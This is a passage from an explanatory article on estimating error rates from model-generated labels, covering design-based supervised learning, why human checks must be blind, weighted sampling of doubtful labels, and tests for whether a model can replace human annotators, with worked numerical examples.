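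A related method can use a mediocre model more efficiently. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which first predicts the human label from the model's label and any other available information. In the example, people confirmed 28 of the model's 48 flags and flagged 8 of the 352 steps the model had not, so a step flagged by the model would count as 58% likely to be wrong and any other step as 2% likely. Using these predictions in place of *f* gives the same corrected rate but lowers the standard error to about 1.12 points, as if people had labelled about 650 steps. The method also works for regressions, such as testing whether models make more errors in longer traces. In tests on 18 tasks from the social sciences, it had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

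Neither method corrects individual labels. The group learns that about 9% of steps are wrong, but not which of the model's 1,200 flags to remove.

Some evidence also suggests that groups with few human labels should use them alone. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from social science with 18 models, the largest from the GPT-4o generation. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing positions than another's. Using 100 human labels alone, researchers would have reported an effect that wasn't there about 10% of the time. Mixing human and model labels without a correction raised this to 30% to 40%. Corrections reduced it to the intended level, but increased the share of real effects that researchers would have missed by up to 60 percentage points. The models are now old,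 and better ones would make corrected estimates more precise.

### Why the sample has to be blind

The correction counts the model's label as right when it matches the person's label and wrong when it doesn't. If people have seen the model's labels, some of the matches are there because people copied them.

Suppose the same people label the same 400 steps with the model's flags in view. They accept 12 of the 20 flags they would have rejected, and overlook 4 of the 8 errors that the model missed. They now flag 28 + 12 + 4 = 44 steps:

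| | Blind | Model's label visible | Every label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that people flag | 36 | 44 | 48 |
| Corrected rate | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| Standard error (points) | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

The estimate moves towards the model's 12%, and its standard error shrinks because people and the model differ less often. In the middle column, the 95% interval of 9.2% to 12.8% excludes the 9% that blind labelling gives. If people accept everything, the estimate equals the model's own rate and looks very precise. This shift is plausible because annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tended to defer to a model's labels when they could see them.

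Blind labels can also be wrong, and their errors pass into the result. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated annotators who made more mistakes on difficult items. They estimated how strongly a label depended on another variable, where the true value was 1. When the correction treated the annotators' majority label as the truth, the estimates were far too low, and none of the 95% intervals contained 1. Voting did not help because the annotators tended to make mistakes on the same items. The overall rate was much less affected, with an average error below 1 percentage point, because mistakes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

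Chew and Williams propose having an expert label a random part of the sample, using those labels to correct the annotators' labels, and then using the corrected labels to correct the model's. This removed nearly all the bias, as did using the expert's labels alone. Including the annotators' labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% when they contained useful information. The expert still has to be right, or at least apply the rule that the group wants to measure.

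### Checking doubtful labels more often

A group can look for errors and also estimate their number. It can check doubtful labels more often, as long as every label has some chance of selection and the group records that chance. To estimate the number of errors, the group weights each checked label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 steps, and the group plans to publish the first model's labels. People label a random 300 of the disagreements and 100 of the 9,000 agreements, again without seeing the models' labels. They find that the first model's label is wrong in 150 of the 300 disagreements and 2 of the 100 agreements. Each sampled disagreement represents about 3.3 steps and each sampled agreement represents 90, so the group estimates 500 wrong labels where the models disagree and 180 where they agree. If people had labeled only disagreements,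 they would have had no evidence of the wrong labels among the agreements. The estimate of 180 is very uncertain, because 2 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with about 20 to 630 errors in the 9,000 agreements. A group that wanted a more precise estimate would need to label more of the agreements.

This works only if every category has some chance of being checked. If people always read the 400 labels with the lowest scores, nobody will ever read a label with a high score, and no weighting can make up for that. Similarly, Chew and Williams recommend that experts review some of the items on which annotators agree, as well as those on which they disagree, because otherwise nobody can discover what kinds of mistakes occur on apparently easy items.

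### Deciding whether a model can replace people

A group may also want to know whether it could use the model in place of another annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the group then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, compare the model's label and that annotator's label with the labels of the remaining people.
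2. Count the share of items on which the model is at least as close to the others as the annotator is, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the fact that the model is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

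Suppose A and B mark step 3 of the ticket trace, C marks step 4, and the model marks step 3. With C left out, the model matches both A and B, and C matches neither, so the model wins. With A left out, the model and A each match B but not C, so they tie.

The result depends heavily on the allowance, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose that on 100 steps, an expert's label is closer to her colleagues' labels 18 times, the model's is closer 10 times, and they tie 72 times. The model is 8 points behind but beats her under the 0.2 allowance, and it passes if the results for her colleagues are the same. It would fail with the crowdworkers' allowance of 0.1. Passing therefore means the model is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than saying it is as good as an expert.

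Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. Every model tested on images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

The test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again. By default, the disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most 10%. For example, if people reach an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group must reach at least 0.56, by a statistically reliable margin.

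Of 201 combinations of a model and a dataset, 35% passed with a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and 47% passed with the model's best prompt. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets. One collection of images has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with actual accuracy. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

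Both tests depend on the quality of the human labels. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a model pass by comparing it with weak annotators. In the newer test, even random labels can pass when the human annotators' alpha is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The annotators also have to work without seeing the model's labels, since a model will easily match people who have seen them.

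Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with most of the annotators. In the older test, a model that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score, even when the majority is wrong. If most annotators mark step 4 of the ticket trace because they misread the rule, a model that correctly marks step 3 will score lower than one that makes the same mistake as the annotators.
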